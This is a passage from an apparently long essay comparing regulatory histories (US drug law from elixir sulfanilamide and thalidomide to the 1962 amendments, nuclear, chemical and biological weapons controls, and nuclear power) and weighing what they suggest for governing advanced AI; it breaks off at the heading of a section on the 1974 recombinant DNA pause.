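The FDA could seize the drug only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. It contained none, so it was misbranded. Ballentine notes that if the label had said "solution", the company would not have broken the law and the FDA would have had no authority to ensure the drug's recovery. The owner, Samuel Massengill, said that his firm had supplied a legitimate professional demand and that he did not feel any responsibility.

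After-the-fact regulation worked fairly well here once officials had a legal ground for it. The harm appeared within weeks and looked much the same in every patient, and officials used paper records to trace most of the bottles. But Massengill's carelessness fits Shavell's point about companies that don't know how dangerous their products are. A rule requiring tests would have made the company check whether its product was safe.

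### The 60-day rule

A bill to replace the 1906 Act had been stuck in Congress since 1933. After the deaths, legislators took it up seriously and added a section on new drugs. Under the Act that U.S. Congress (1938) passed, nobody could sell a new drug across state lines until an application for it had taken effect. The application had to include full reports of safety tests, a list of ingredients, a description of the manufacturing methods and the proposed label. It took effect on the sixtieth day after filing unless officials refused it or postponed the date, which they could move to no later than 180 days after filing. The applicant had a right to a hearing and could appeal to a court.

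This combined notification with prior approval. Officials could refuse an application merely because it contained too little information to show whether the drug was safe. They did not have to prove that the drug was dangerous, whereas under the 1906 Act they had to prove that a label was false.

Companies continued to bring out drugs under the new rule. FDA's *Drugs and Foods Under the 1938 Act and Its Amendments* reports more than 6,000 applications in the first nine years and 13,000 by 1962. The agency approved the first applications for penicillin in September 1943. It also allowed drugs with serious dangers onto the market. In the early 1950s, doctors found that the antibiotic chloramphenicol could cause fatal blood disorders. In response, the FDA began to build a voluntary system for hospitals to report bad reactions, so the 1938 regime came to rely on learning by doing as well as on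 tests before sale.

### Thalidomide

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative developed by the West German company Chemie Grünenthal. The FDA gave the file to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and doctor who had joined the agency about a month earlier. According to the agency's historian John Swann in FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, the evidence struck her as closer to testimonials than to rigorous clinical work. She returned the application as incomplete before the 60-day review period ended.

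If Frances Kelsey of the FDA had done nothing, Merrell could have sold thalidomide from November 1960, about a year before anyone connected it with birth defects. Postponing the decision would have delayed sales only until about March 1961. The FDA could keep the drug off the market for longer because it had the power to reject an application for lack of evidence.

At first Kelsey wanted data on thalidomide's long-term toxicity because of the way people use sedatives. Early in 1961 she learned from a British medical journal that some patients taking the drug had developed nerve damage in their hands and feet. She then asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy, partly because during the Second World War she had studied how drugs cross the placenta. Merrell complained to her superior and threatened to go to the commissioner, but her colleagues supported her. Late that year a paediatrician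 in Germany and a gynaecologist in Australia independently linked the drug to a rare defect in which a baby's hands grow directly from the shoulders or the feet from the hips. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

In West Germany, by contrast, people could buy thalidomide over the counter from 1957 to 1961. The country had no effective drug law and left most oversight to the medical profession. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* (Nemec and Olszynko-Gryn, 2021) puts the number of children injured there at about 5,000, many of whom died young, and the worldwide number at 10,000 or more.

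In Britain, where doctors prescribed thalidomide widely from 1958, several hundred children injured by the drug survived. British rules were just as loose. The historian Toine Pieters writes that Britain had no national system to control the testing of new medicines, and left toxicity checks to the good sense of researchers and companies. In 1963 the Labour politician Richard Crossman, quoted by the consumer group Social Audit, said the country had suddenly realized that a manufacturer could sell any drug, "however inadequately tested", without satisfying an independent body.

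If the United States had approved thalidomide, one year of sales might have injured around 4,000 American children. This very rough estimate applies West Germany's rate of about 1,250 injured children for each year of sales to a population more than three times as large. The number could have been much lower, since Americans might have needed a prescription and a new drug takes time to catch on.

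Thalidomide was subject to different rules in different countries during the same years. The argument from history depends on this kind of comparison, and this one favours prior approval. There are three reasons not to rely too heavily on it. First, the outcome depended on Kelsey as well as the law. Canada also required companies to submit safety evidence for new drugs, but it allowed thalidomide on to the market in 1961.

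American law also had a large gap, because the 1938 Act hardly controlled the distribution of drugs for research. Merrell had given out more than two million tablets for what it called an investigation. Over 1,000 doctors received the drug and gave it to between 15,000 and 20,000 patients, including more than 600 pregnant women. Swann, writing for the FDA, counts about 17 American babies with the limb defects. The mothers of about ten had received the drug through the supposed investigation, and in the other cases the parents had brought it in from abroad.

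Americans learned of thalidomide's dangers while its approval was delayed, but only because people in other countries were already taking it. Kelsey learned of the nerve damage from patients abroad, and doctors discovered the birth defects by seeing injured babies. According to *The History of Thalidomide*, nobody had tested the drug on pregnant animals before it went into use. If every country had held it back without requiring that test, the danger might have stayed hidden. Delaying a drug protects a country if people elsewhere take it first, or if someone uses the time to run the right experiment.

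### What Congress added in 1962

The law that followed grew out of hearings on the drug industry that Senator Estes Kefauver opened in 1959 because he was concerned about large price markups. A former company executive testified that the industry's advertising was bad, but that the bigger problem was that some of its products didn't work. Kefauver introduced a bill in 1961. The industry and the American Medical Association opposed it, and the White House did not support it at first. In July 1962 his staff leaked the story of Kelsey and thalidomide to the *Washington Post*. President Kennedy signed the bill into law that October.

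The *Drug Amendments of 1962* required drug makers to show that a new drug was effective as well as safe. They had to provide "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts, including studies in patients. A controlled study compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't. The amendments don't mention assigning patients at random or keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got the drug, but the FDA came to treat trials that do both as the standard.

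Congress also ended automatic approval. The agency had 180 days to approve an application or offer the maker a hearing, and the drug stayed off the market until the agency approved it. The agency could now require animal tests before any human trial. Researchers had to get their subjects' consent, except where they judged this infeasible or against the patient's interests. Makers had to report what they learned about a drug after it went on sale.

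Critics point out that thalidomide did not justify the new test of effectiveness. *Deadly Overcaution*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, calls the reform ironic. Thalidomide seemed to work as a sedative but was unsafe, and the FDA had used its existing powers over safety to keep it off the market.

They are right about the history, though mainly about the effectiveness rule. The new controls on research responded directly to Merrell's two million tablets, and requiring positive approval meant that a drug could no longer reach the market because a slow or overworked reviewer had missed a deadline. The effectiveness rule needs a different justification. One argument is that safety is relative, which a British government sub-committee made in a report that appears in Hansard (1962), the record of Parliament. It said that a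 drug's safety depends on both its toxicity and the disease it treats. A cancer patient may reasonably accept side effects that nobody should risk for a headache, provided the drug works against the cancer. Before 1962 the FDA had already decided in some cases that a drug could not be safe unless it worked.

*Deadly Overcaution* also argues more broadly that officials' incentives favor caution. Officials get blamed for approving a bad drug but rarely for delaying a good one, because the patients who die waiting for a good drug generally don't know it exists. Alexander Schmidt, a former FDA commissioner, said he could not find one case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug. Kelsey received a presidential medal for withholding approval, but an official would probably not get one for approving a useful drug six months early.

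This is a good reason to expect too much caution, but it doesn't show how much. Economists have since tried to estimate the drugs and lives lost. The bias can weaken when patients waiting for drugs organise. AIDS patients demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters in 1988. The agency had already begun in 1987 to let people with life-threatening illnesses use promising experimental drugs. In 1992 it formalised a faster approval route, in which it accepts early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, before anyone has shown that patients live longer.

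### The review of older drugs

The 1962 law also covered medicines that the FDA had cleared since 1938 for safety alone. In 1966 the agency hired the National Academy of Sciences to find out which of them worked. The Academy's panels examined more than 3,000 products with over 16,000 therapeutic claims, and found no well-designed controlled trials for some groups of heart and circulatory drugs.

By 1984 the agency had classified 2,225 of 3,443 products (about 65 percent) as effective and 1,051 (just over 30 percent) as not effective. The other 167 cases were pending.

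These labels are crude. The FDA told Congress that "effective" meant effective for at least one use, so a product could pass even if it failed for several other uses on its label (answers reprinted in Karst, 2016, *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*). "Not effective" meant that the maker had not produced substantial evidence of effectiveness, so some of these drugs may have worked. The count also gives an obscure tonic the same weight as a drug that saved thousands of lives, and it leaves out many products. The FDA estimated that for each drug it had cleared, five identical or similar ones were on the market.

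Most of the drugs worked even though nobody had required their makers to prove it, which is a fair point in favor of light regulation. But the other third had been on sale for up to 24 years before the 1962 law, and ordinary use had not driven them off the market. Many illnesses come and go or get better by themselves, so a doctor who gives a useless pill will see some patients recover. Without a comparison group, neither the doctor nor the patient can tell that the pill did nothing. Learning by doing exposed the elixir in five weeks because the deaths were sudden and strange. It took about four years to expose thalidomide, even though the birth defect it caused was normally so rare that doctors noticed clusters. It may never expose a drug that merely fails to work.

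Removing the drugs that failed review was slow. The reviewers called Panalba, a popular Upjohn Company drug, hazardous. When the FDA moved to take it off the market, Upjohn sued in federal court (Mintz, 1969). Other cases have lasted much longer. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a final decision on a group of hormone tablets dated 27 May 2026, almost 64 years after the law, and five proceedings that are still open. The drugs in those proceedings may stay on sale in the meantime. This closely matches Collingridge's prediction about controlling a technology late. A maker has to persuade the agency before it can sell a drug, but once the drug is on sale, the maker has customers, revenue and a reason to fight every step in court.

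### Disasters, reforms and causes

The 1938 and 1962 laws each passed after a disaster, but both bills were already before Congress. The elixir sulfanilamide deaths led Congress to add the section on new drugs to the first bill. Thalidomide mostly helped Kefauver get the votes for the second, which he had designed for other reasons. So the content of a reform may have little to do with the disaster that gets it passed, and the fact that a law followed a disaster is not evidence that it works.

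Not every disaster leads to reform. Dinitrophenol killed and blinded people for years before 1938 but did not prompt Congress to act. People remember Elixir Sulfanilamide better partly because it led to a law. A history built around laws has a selection problem like survivorship bias, because it tends to leave out the disasters that led to none and so makes societies look quicker to learn than they are.

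Countries also drew different lessons from thalidomide. Britain set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs, which advised manufacturers under a voluntary scheme, and didn't pass a Medicines Act until 1968. The voluntary scheme had a good enough reputation that Hartley and Maynard (1982) discussed going back to it. If it did work well, there was a third option besides the American law and the free-for-all that Crossman described.

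West Germany had by far the most victims of the three countries and in some ways learned the least. In 1967 a British paediatrician warned that hormone pills used as pregnancy tests might cause birth defects. The link was disputed, but safer tests existed. Sweden banned the pills for this use in 1972 and the United States did so in 1975, but a version stayed on the market in West Germany until 1981. Nemec and Olszynko-Gryn found that the manufacturer, Schering, preferred to respond only to pressure from health authorities.

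Comparing American medicine before and after each law does not isolate the law's effect, because too much else was changing. The timing of scientific discoveries mainly explains why insulin appeared under the 1906 Act and penicillin under the 1938 Act. A later fall in the number of new drugs could reflect stricter rules, or the fact that researchers had already found the drugs that were easier to find. Historians also cannot count the harmful drugs that chemists never made because they would have had to test them, or the good medicines that companies dropped for the same reason. Much of the history comes from the FDA's own historians and staff writers, who naturally give the agency's powers a large share of the credit.

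This history shows that lightly regulated technologies do not always turn out well. The rules before 1938 allowed both sulfanilamide and the poisonous elixir made from it, and Europe's looser rules allowed thalidomide. The history also shows that requiring prior approval does not stop useful invention altogether, since penicillin and thousands of other drugs reached patients under the 1938 Act.

Governments could learn from these mistakes because their scale was limited. A drug harms only the people who take it and sometimes their children, so the damage can grow no faster than sales. The elixir killed just over 100 people in a country of about 130 million, and inspectors could collect the bottles. Thalidomide was a far larger disaster, but the injuries stopped within months of its withdrawal, and governments could change the rules before the next drug.

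## Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and nuclear power

The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima had killed between 70,000 and 140,000 people by the end of 1945. No government has let companies develop weapons of mass destruction freely, so there is no example of permissionless innovation to compare with strict rules. The history of these weapons can still show whether strict rules are obeyed and who breaks them. Nuclear power relies on the same physics as nuclear weapons, and defenders of permissionless innovation think strict rules did the most damage there.

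| Technology | Main rule | Who checks | A notable failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | State monopoly at home; a treaty against their spread since 1970 | International inspectors, mainly in states without the bomb | North Korea left the treaty and built bombs |
| Chemical weapons | Ban since 1997 | International inspectors | Syria used sarin after joining |
| Biological weapons | Ban since 1975 | Nobody | The secret Soviet programme |
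| Nuclear power | Prior approval | National regulators | Chernobyl |

### Secrecy and the state monopoly

Physicists made the first attempt to control nuclear weapons, before any existed. Leo Szilard, who saw early that a chain reaction might make a bomb possible, pressed his colleagues to keep their work on fission secret. He had limited or ambiguous success, according to Katja Grace, whose study is one of 43 works drawing lessons for AI from nuclear history that *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews. The wartime American government went much further and hid even the discovery of plutonium, according to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), but Soviet spies at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, passed the work to Moscow. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the Americans. Henry Stimson, the American Secretary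 of War, had argued that nobody can hide facts about nature, and that trying to would encourage the Soviets to build a bomb in secret.

After the war, the United States put the materials under state control as well. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave a new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material in the country, meaning plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else that could sustain a chain reaction. The Commission also owned every plant that could produce enough of it for a bomb within a reasonable time. Private researchers could run smaller facilities and get material from the Commission, but never enough for a weapon, and the Commission had to take the material back from anyone who ignored its safety standards. Anyone who bought, sold or exported mined uranium ore needed a licence, unless the quantity was unimportant.

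In the Act's opening section, Congress acknowledged that nobody could yet determine the effects of civilian atomic energy, and said it expected to revise the law. It did so in 1954, allowing private companies to own reactors under licence.

No private group has ever built a nuclear bomb. The law is probably only part of the reason, since the wartime project employed more than 100,000 people and few private groups could have matched that. The monopoly also did not restrain the governments that held it. Summerscales puts world production between the early 1950s and the mid-1980s at well over 50,000 nuclear weapons. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected, and fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The Commission was learning by doing, and it did not need outside approval for the test.

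### The Baruch Plan

A state monopoly doesn't remove the danger of a race between states. In March 1946 an American committee proposed an international authority that would own all uranium and thorium mines, oversee nuclear research and production, and inspect countries for secret weapons work. The proposal's main author, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wanted to control materials because he thought secrecy wouldn't last.

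Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan at the United Nations, made it tougher. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) singles out his addition of automatic punishment for violations. No member of the Security Council could veto the punishment, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union proposed the reverse, with disarmament before controls. Ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's proposals at the end of 1946. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further because of the Soviet veto in the Security Council.

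The Soviet cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* make it look unlikely that even a gentler plan would have succeeded, although Summerscales says the Soviets were cautiously interested in the committee's version and saw Baruch's as an attempt to preserve American dominance. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. His foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested adding international inspection to the Soviet proposals after the Americans attacked them for leaving it out, which looks more like a debating tactic than a change of heart. Forty years later Andrei Gromyko, who had negotiated for Moscow, said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

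The plan also had a technical weakness. It assumed that uranium was rare, but by the 1950s prospectors had found it in many places, so controlling the mines would have become unworkable even if every country had signed.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections

In 1953 President Eisenhower tried a different bargain, Atoms for Peace, under which the United States shared civilian nuclear knowledge with countries that promised not to use it for weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was set up in 1957 to oversee the arrangement. Summerscales links Atoms for Peace to the later weapons programmes of France, India and Pakistan. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

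The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 turned the bargain into general law. The five states that had already tested bombs could keep them but promised to negotiate on disarmament. Every other country that joined gave up the right to build them in return for access to civilian technology. Each of these countries declares its nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements, and leave seals and cameras to detect any movement of material between visits. They look for the loss of enough material for one bomb, which the agency puts at eight kilograms for plutonium.

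IAEA inspections of declared sites catch cheating with declared material, but Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the IAEA asked members to accept broader inspections, in which officials can take environmental samples and visit undeclared places. Many, but not all, have agreed.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and then joined. The treaty is only one possible reason that the number is well below what Kennedy feared. Germany and Japan had American protection, bombs are expensive, and the countries that signed most readily were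 often those that wanted a bomb least.

Diplomats from 130 states met for four weeks in New York in spring 2026 to review the treaty and could not agree on a final document, the third such failure in a row, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The United States insisted on a sentence about Iran, which the IAEA's board had formally found in breach of its inspection agreement. Iran objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites that were under inspection. The conference president called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes only that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes, because one has prevented agreement at each of the last three. The treaty and its inspections remain in force.

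### Two bans, one with inspections

Governments tried to ban the use of poison gas long before they banned its possession. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlawed chemical and biological warfare but let countries keep the weapons, and had no means of enforcement. The European powers did not use gas against one another in the Second World War, though fear of retaliation may explain that as well as the Protocol does. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia, and Japan used it in China, against opponents who could not retaliate with gas.

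The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the Security Council, where the accused country may hold a veto. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has an organisation in The Hague that checks members' declarations, inspects chemical plants and monitors the destruction of stockpiles.

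The Soviet Union helped write the biological convention and then broke it on an enormous scale. Around 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation that developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. At its height the wider programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues could map where the victims had been only after the Soviet Union collapsed, and they found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. It had taken more than a decade to trace the deaths to the plant because the Soviet government controlled the evidence.

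By contrast, Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and finished destroying them under international inspection in 2017. The United States destroyed its last chemical weapons in 2023, which completed the destruction of all stockpiles declared by members of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Inspections do not explain the whole difference between the chemical and biological weapons treaties. The chemical convention took effect after the Cold War, when Russia was poorer, more open and receiving foreign money to destroy its chemical weapons. Bulk chemicals are also easier to inspect than microbes, since an army needs tonnes of nerve agent, while a laboratory can grow a new batch of anthrax from a tiny sample. Countries have also cheated on the chemical convention despite its inspections. Syria joined in 2013, and international investigators found that its government used sarin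 in 2017. In 2018 attackers in England poisoned a former Russian spy with a nerve agent that Russia had never declared.

There is better evidence that inspections can reveal something even in biology. After a senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989, British and American experts got permission to visit several of its sites in 1991. They found large fermenters and chambers for testing explosives with germs, which made the official story hard to believe. If inspectors had had a routine right to visit, they might have raised the alarm earlier, though that would hardly have guaranteed an end to the programme.

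### Aum Shinrikyo

Treaties bind governments, but private groups have also used chemical weapons. Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious cult with money, trained scientists and its own chemical plant. It released sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people, and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing at least 13 and sending thousands to hospital.

This was mostly a failure of domestic law and policing. Making sarin was not a crime in Japan until Parliament banned it a month after the subway attack, and the Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force. Police had found chemical traces of sarin near the cult's compound in late 1994 but had not raided it. The first attack was a smaller disaster that came nine months before the subway attack, and the authorities failed to use the warning.

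Aum had tried biological weapons first. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo building, but it had grown a harmless strain used in vaccines. Its attempts with botulinum toxin also failed. The cult's incompetence protected Tokyo more than any rule did. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) worries that AI could supply the expertise such groups have lacked.

### Firearms

Countries control guns to very different degrees. American federal law lets most adults buy a gun after a background check, and often without a check if the seller is private. Japan requires a class, a written exam, a shooting test and police interviews, and people there rarely shoot and kill more than about ten others a year. In the United States, more than 40,000 people a year die from gunshots, over half of them by suicide. The two countries differ in so many other ways that the gap can't measure the effect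 of their gun laws. Australia banned most semi-automatic rifles after a massacre in 1996 and bought back about 650,000 guns. Gun deaths had already been falling and then fell faster, but researchers still disagree about how much the law contributed.

In 2005 Congress protected gun makers and sellers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. The gun industry, like websites under Section 230, was lightly regulated and also received an exemption from liability.

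### Good governance or luck?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Whether this shows that the controls work depends partly on how close the world has come to disaster. Among the best documented near misses are these:

- In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of its arming steps, and a government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented an explosion.
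- In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped warning charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By a crew member's account, which some historians doubt, the captain wanted to fire it and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it.
- In November 1979 a training tape made American warning screens show a massive Soviet attack.
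- In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm because he thought a real attack would be much larger.

One can read the same incidents as evidence of resilience. The switch worked, other radars contradicted the screens, and governments learned from the dangers they had faced. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline after the Cuban crisis, and the United States fitted its weapons with coded locks. But in the submarine and in Petrov's bunker, the outcome seems to have depended heavily on who happened to be there. The political scientist Scott Sagan went through the American records for *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many more dangerous incidents than he had expected, and that military organisations often played them down instead of learning from them.

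The absence of nuclear war is, by itself, weaker evidence that the risk was low than people tend to think. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent a year since the first Soviet test, the chance of getting through the 77 years to 2026 without one would be about 46 percent. At 2 percent a year, it would be 21 percent. So avoiding nuclear war for this long would not be very surprising even if the risk had been much higher than anyone should accept.

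Survivorship bias further weakens the inference. Suppose we start by giving equal odds to a safe world, with a 0.1 percent annual risk of nuclear war, and a dangerous one, with a 2 percent risk. Seventy-seven years without nuclear war would raise the probability of the safe world to about 81 percent. But if a nuclear war would have left no survivors, anyone looking back would see a record without one in either world. Some philosophers conclude that the record should then leave the probability at 50 percent. Others reply that our existence is itself evidence for the safe world, which restores the original update. In practice, a nuclear war would probably leave many survivors, so the bias is only partial.

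Near misses are more useful evidence here because people survive them. If four incidents each had a 5 percent chance of leading to war, the chance that at least one would do so was about 19 percent. Nobody knows the true figures, and archives may contain other incidents that are not yet public. Still, it seems that governance reduced the danger and that the world also needed some luck. The record does not support the idea that a technology must be safe because it has not yet caused a catastrophe.

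### The case that precaution stifled nuclear power

The defenders have a much stronger case on reactors. In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, Thierer, now a senior fellow there, calls nuclear power "the ultimate example" of an industry regulated out of existence as a precaution. That is an exaggeration, since reactors still produce about 9 percent of the world's electricity and nearly a fifth of America's. But American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and have finished very few new ones since the 1990s.

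The loss matters because the main alternative was coal. The research group Our World in Data, drawing on several studies, estimates that accidents and air pollution cause about 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal, 2.8 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear power. (A terawatt-hour is roughly what 100,000 American homes use in a year.) The nuclear figure includes Chernobyl and Fukushima, but estimates of Chernobyl's eventual cancer deaths vary widely. Dividing an estimate near the top of the range, 60,000, by the roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours that reactors have produced gives a rate of 0.6, and coal would still be about 40 times as deadly.

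Nuclear power is the best real example of Wildavsky's warning that old hazards persist when safer replacements never arrive. Germany's phase-out was close to a natural experiment. No reactor accident there had killed members of the public, but as a precaution the country shut eight reactors soon after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and later closed the rest. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that fossil fuels replaced much of the lost power, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

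It is harder to tell whether regulation also caused the rise in costs. A 2016 study by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compiled construction costs, excluding interest and adjusting for inflation. American reactors begun in the late 1960s cost roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity or less. Those still unfinished when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979 cost about $2,000 to $11,000 per kilowatt. The trend never reversed, and the two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost about $35 billion in total against an original estimate of $14 billion and started up seven years late.

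Defenders of nuclear power blame its high cost on rules that kept changing. In the 1970s, regulators ordered new safety features for half-finished plants, so crews had to tear out work and redo it while interest accumulated. American operators must also keep radiation as low as reasonably achievable, with no level that counts as low enough. If reactors became cheaper, more safety measures would become affordable and therefore "reasonable", so complying with the rules could use up the savings.

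The evidence suggests that several of the rival explanations are partly right. Electricity demand grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates raised the cost of projects that took ten years to build. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) broke down the costs of American plants and found that indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision made up more than half of the increase from 1976 to 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the increase. At recent plants, workers' productivity was as little as a thirteenth of what the industry had expected. Some of the extra engineering was a response to regulation, so the two explanations overlap.

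South Korea's reactor builders also needed licences, but they repeated a few standard designs under one state-owned utility, and Lovering and her colleagues found that their costs fell over time. The cheap American reactors of the 1960s had needed licences too. Reactors can therefore be affordable even when they require prior approval, and the high costs seem to come from unstable requirements combined with custom designs and poor management. This makes nuclear power a stronger argument against unstable regulation than for removing approval altogether.

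The industry also never faced full liability for accidents, which is the alternative to regulation. In 1957 Congress capped the damages a reactor's owner would have to pay after an accident and promised government money above the private insurance, because companies were unwilling to build without a cap. A limit on liability weakens the incentive to take care, as Shavell's model shows. With no licences and full liability, companies might have built fewer reactors than they did under the policy that Thierer criticises.

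### Did early controls help the countries that obeyed them?

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues against the belief that a country must drop its safety rules to win an AI race. Abiri calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it assumes that a lead lasts, that rules slow developers down enough to matter, and that being first makes a country safer.

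The argument that a lead in AI won't last is fairly good. On one public ranking, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The argument that regulation causes little delay is weaker. Abiri notes that Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months, to show that China regulates too, but if leads last only months, a six-month delay could erase one.

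One argument for racing is that the leader's advantages compound while its safety discoveries spread to everyone, so a country that slows down for safety helps its rivals. Abiri replies that early rules on nuclear arms, chemical arms and biotechnology gave the countries that obeyed them a lasting advantage and held bad actors back. Abiri's only support for the claim about weapons is the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is not evidence of what happened after countries signed it.

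The record doesn't support the claim. Most of the controls came late. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came 23 years after Hiroshima, and the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993, 78 years after the first large gas attack of the First World War. The only really early proposal, the Baruch Plan, failed. The five countries with the most lasting advantage under the NPT built bombs before it existed, and the treaty let them keep the weapons it forbids to others.

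Countries that gave up weapons have fared differently. South Africa has suffered no obvious harm from giving up its nuclear weapons. Ukraine returned the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in exchange for assurances about its borders, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine never had full control of those warheads, so it is unclear whether they would have deterred anyone. The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969 and complied with the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, but the Soviet Union violated the convention by building the largest such programme in history.

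Restraint need not be ruinous, at least for a country with other ways to defend itself. The United States lost little by giving up biological weapons, because it had nuclear ones and the Soviet biological weapons never proved useful. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can also trade certain chemicals with each other that they may not sell to non-members, which is a modest reward for joining. These examples fall well short of showing that rules bring an advantage.

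### The nuclear comparison with AI

Hatz finds it understandable that researchers compare AI with nuclear technology. Both are dual-use and came out of scientific breakthroughs, and scientists warned early that each could cause harm on a global scale. Great-power rivalry also shapes both. The comparison is most convincing on rivalry, because agreeing to hold back when a rival may not is about as hard whatever the technology. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz reviews, argue that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the spread of bombs. They see no such shared understanding about AI yet.

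It breaks down over the things that made nuclear controls enforceable.

| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Key material | Plutonium or enriched uranium, which emit radiation | Computer chips, which don't |
| Main developers | Governments | Private companies |
| Facilities | Specialised plants, hard to hide | Data centres, which also do ordinary work |
| Copying the finished product | Needs new material for each bomb | Takes one download |

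Advanced chips are the most promising substitute for uranium because few companies can make them. In another work Hatz reviews, Mauricio Baker argues that checking compliance with an AI treaty might be no harder than it has been for nuclear arms if inspectors concentrate on chips. Girish Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on computing power, point out that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that once a trained model's parameters are public, others can use it without the machines that trained it. The Baruch Plan suggests another limit. Uranium looked scarce in 1946 but wasn't, and a treaty built around today's chips could fail the same way if developers learned to do as much with fewer or simpler ones.

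Abiri concedes that governments can verify nuclear arms but would struggle to monitor AI development inside commercial data centres, which is in tension with using the weapons treaties as a model. Private ownership is another problem, because the 1946 Act applied to an industry that the government had created and already ran. A similar monopoly over AI would require taking over existing companies, and the arms race shows that a state monopoly can itself be dangerous.

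Some of the researchers in Hatz's review draw on reactor safety instead. Akash Wasil and colleagues would require AI developers to show in advance that they can keep certain risks below set thresholds. The history of nuclear power suggests that these thresholds should be set before a company invests and changed only when new evidence requires it.

Biological weapons may be the closer parallel to AI. The knowledge spreads easily, civilian and military work use the same equipment, a small sample is enough to restart production, and outsiders find it hard to tell defensive work from offensive work. Governments agreed to a complete ban but found no workable way to verify compliance, and they later learned from a defector that one of the governments that drafted the ban had been violating it for about fifteen years.

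## Genetic engineering, encryption and the internet

Genetic engineering, encryption and the internet are the best examples for defenders of light regulation. None has caused a catastrophe, and each has brought enormous benefits. But all three began under restrictions, which the American government loosened for different reasons.

| Technology | Early restriction | Main relaxation | Why officials relaxed it |
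|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A voluntary pause in 1974, then strict federal guidelines in 1976 | 1978 to 1982 | Tests and expert reviews found little risk |
| Encryption | Export licences, as for weapons | 1996 to 2000 | Foreign products, lawsuits and lobbying made the controls hard to keep |
| The internet | No commercial use of the government's network | 1989 to 1995 | Businesses and users wanted access |

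### The pause of 1974

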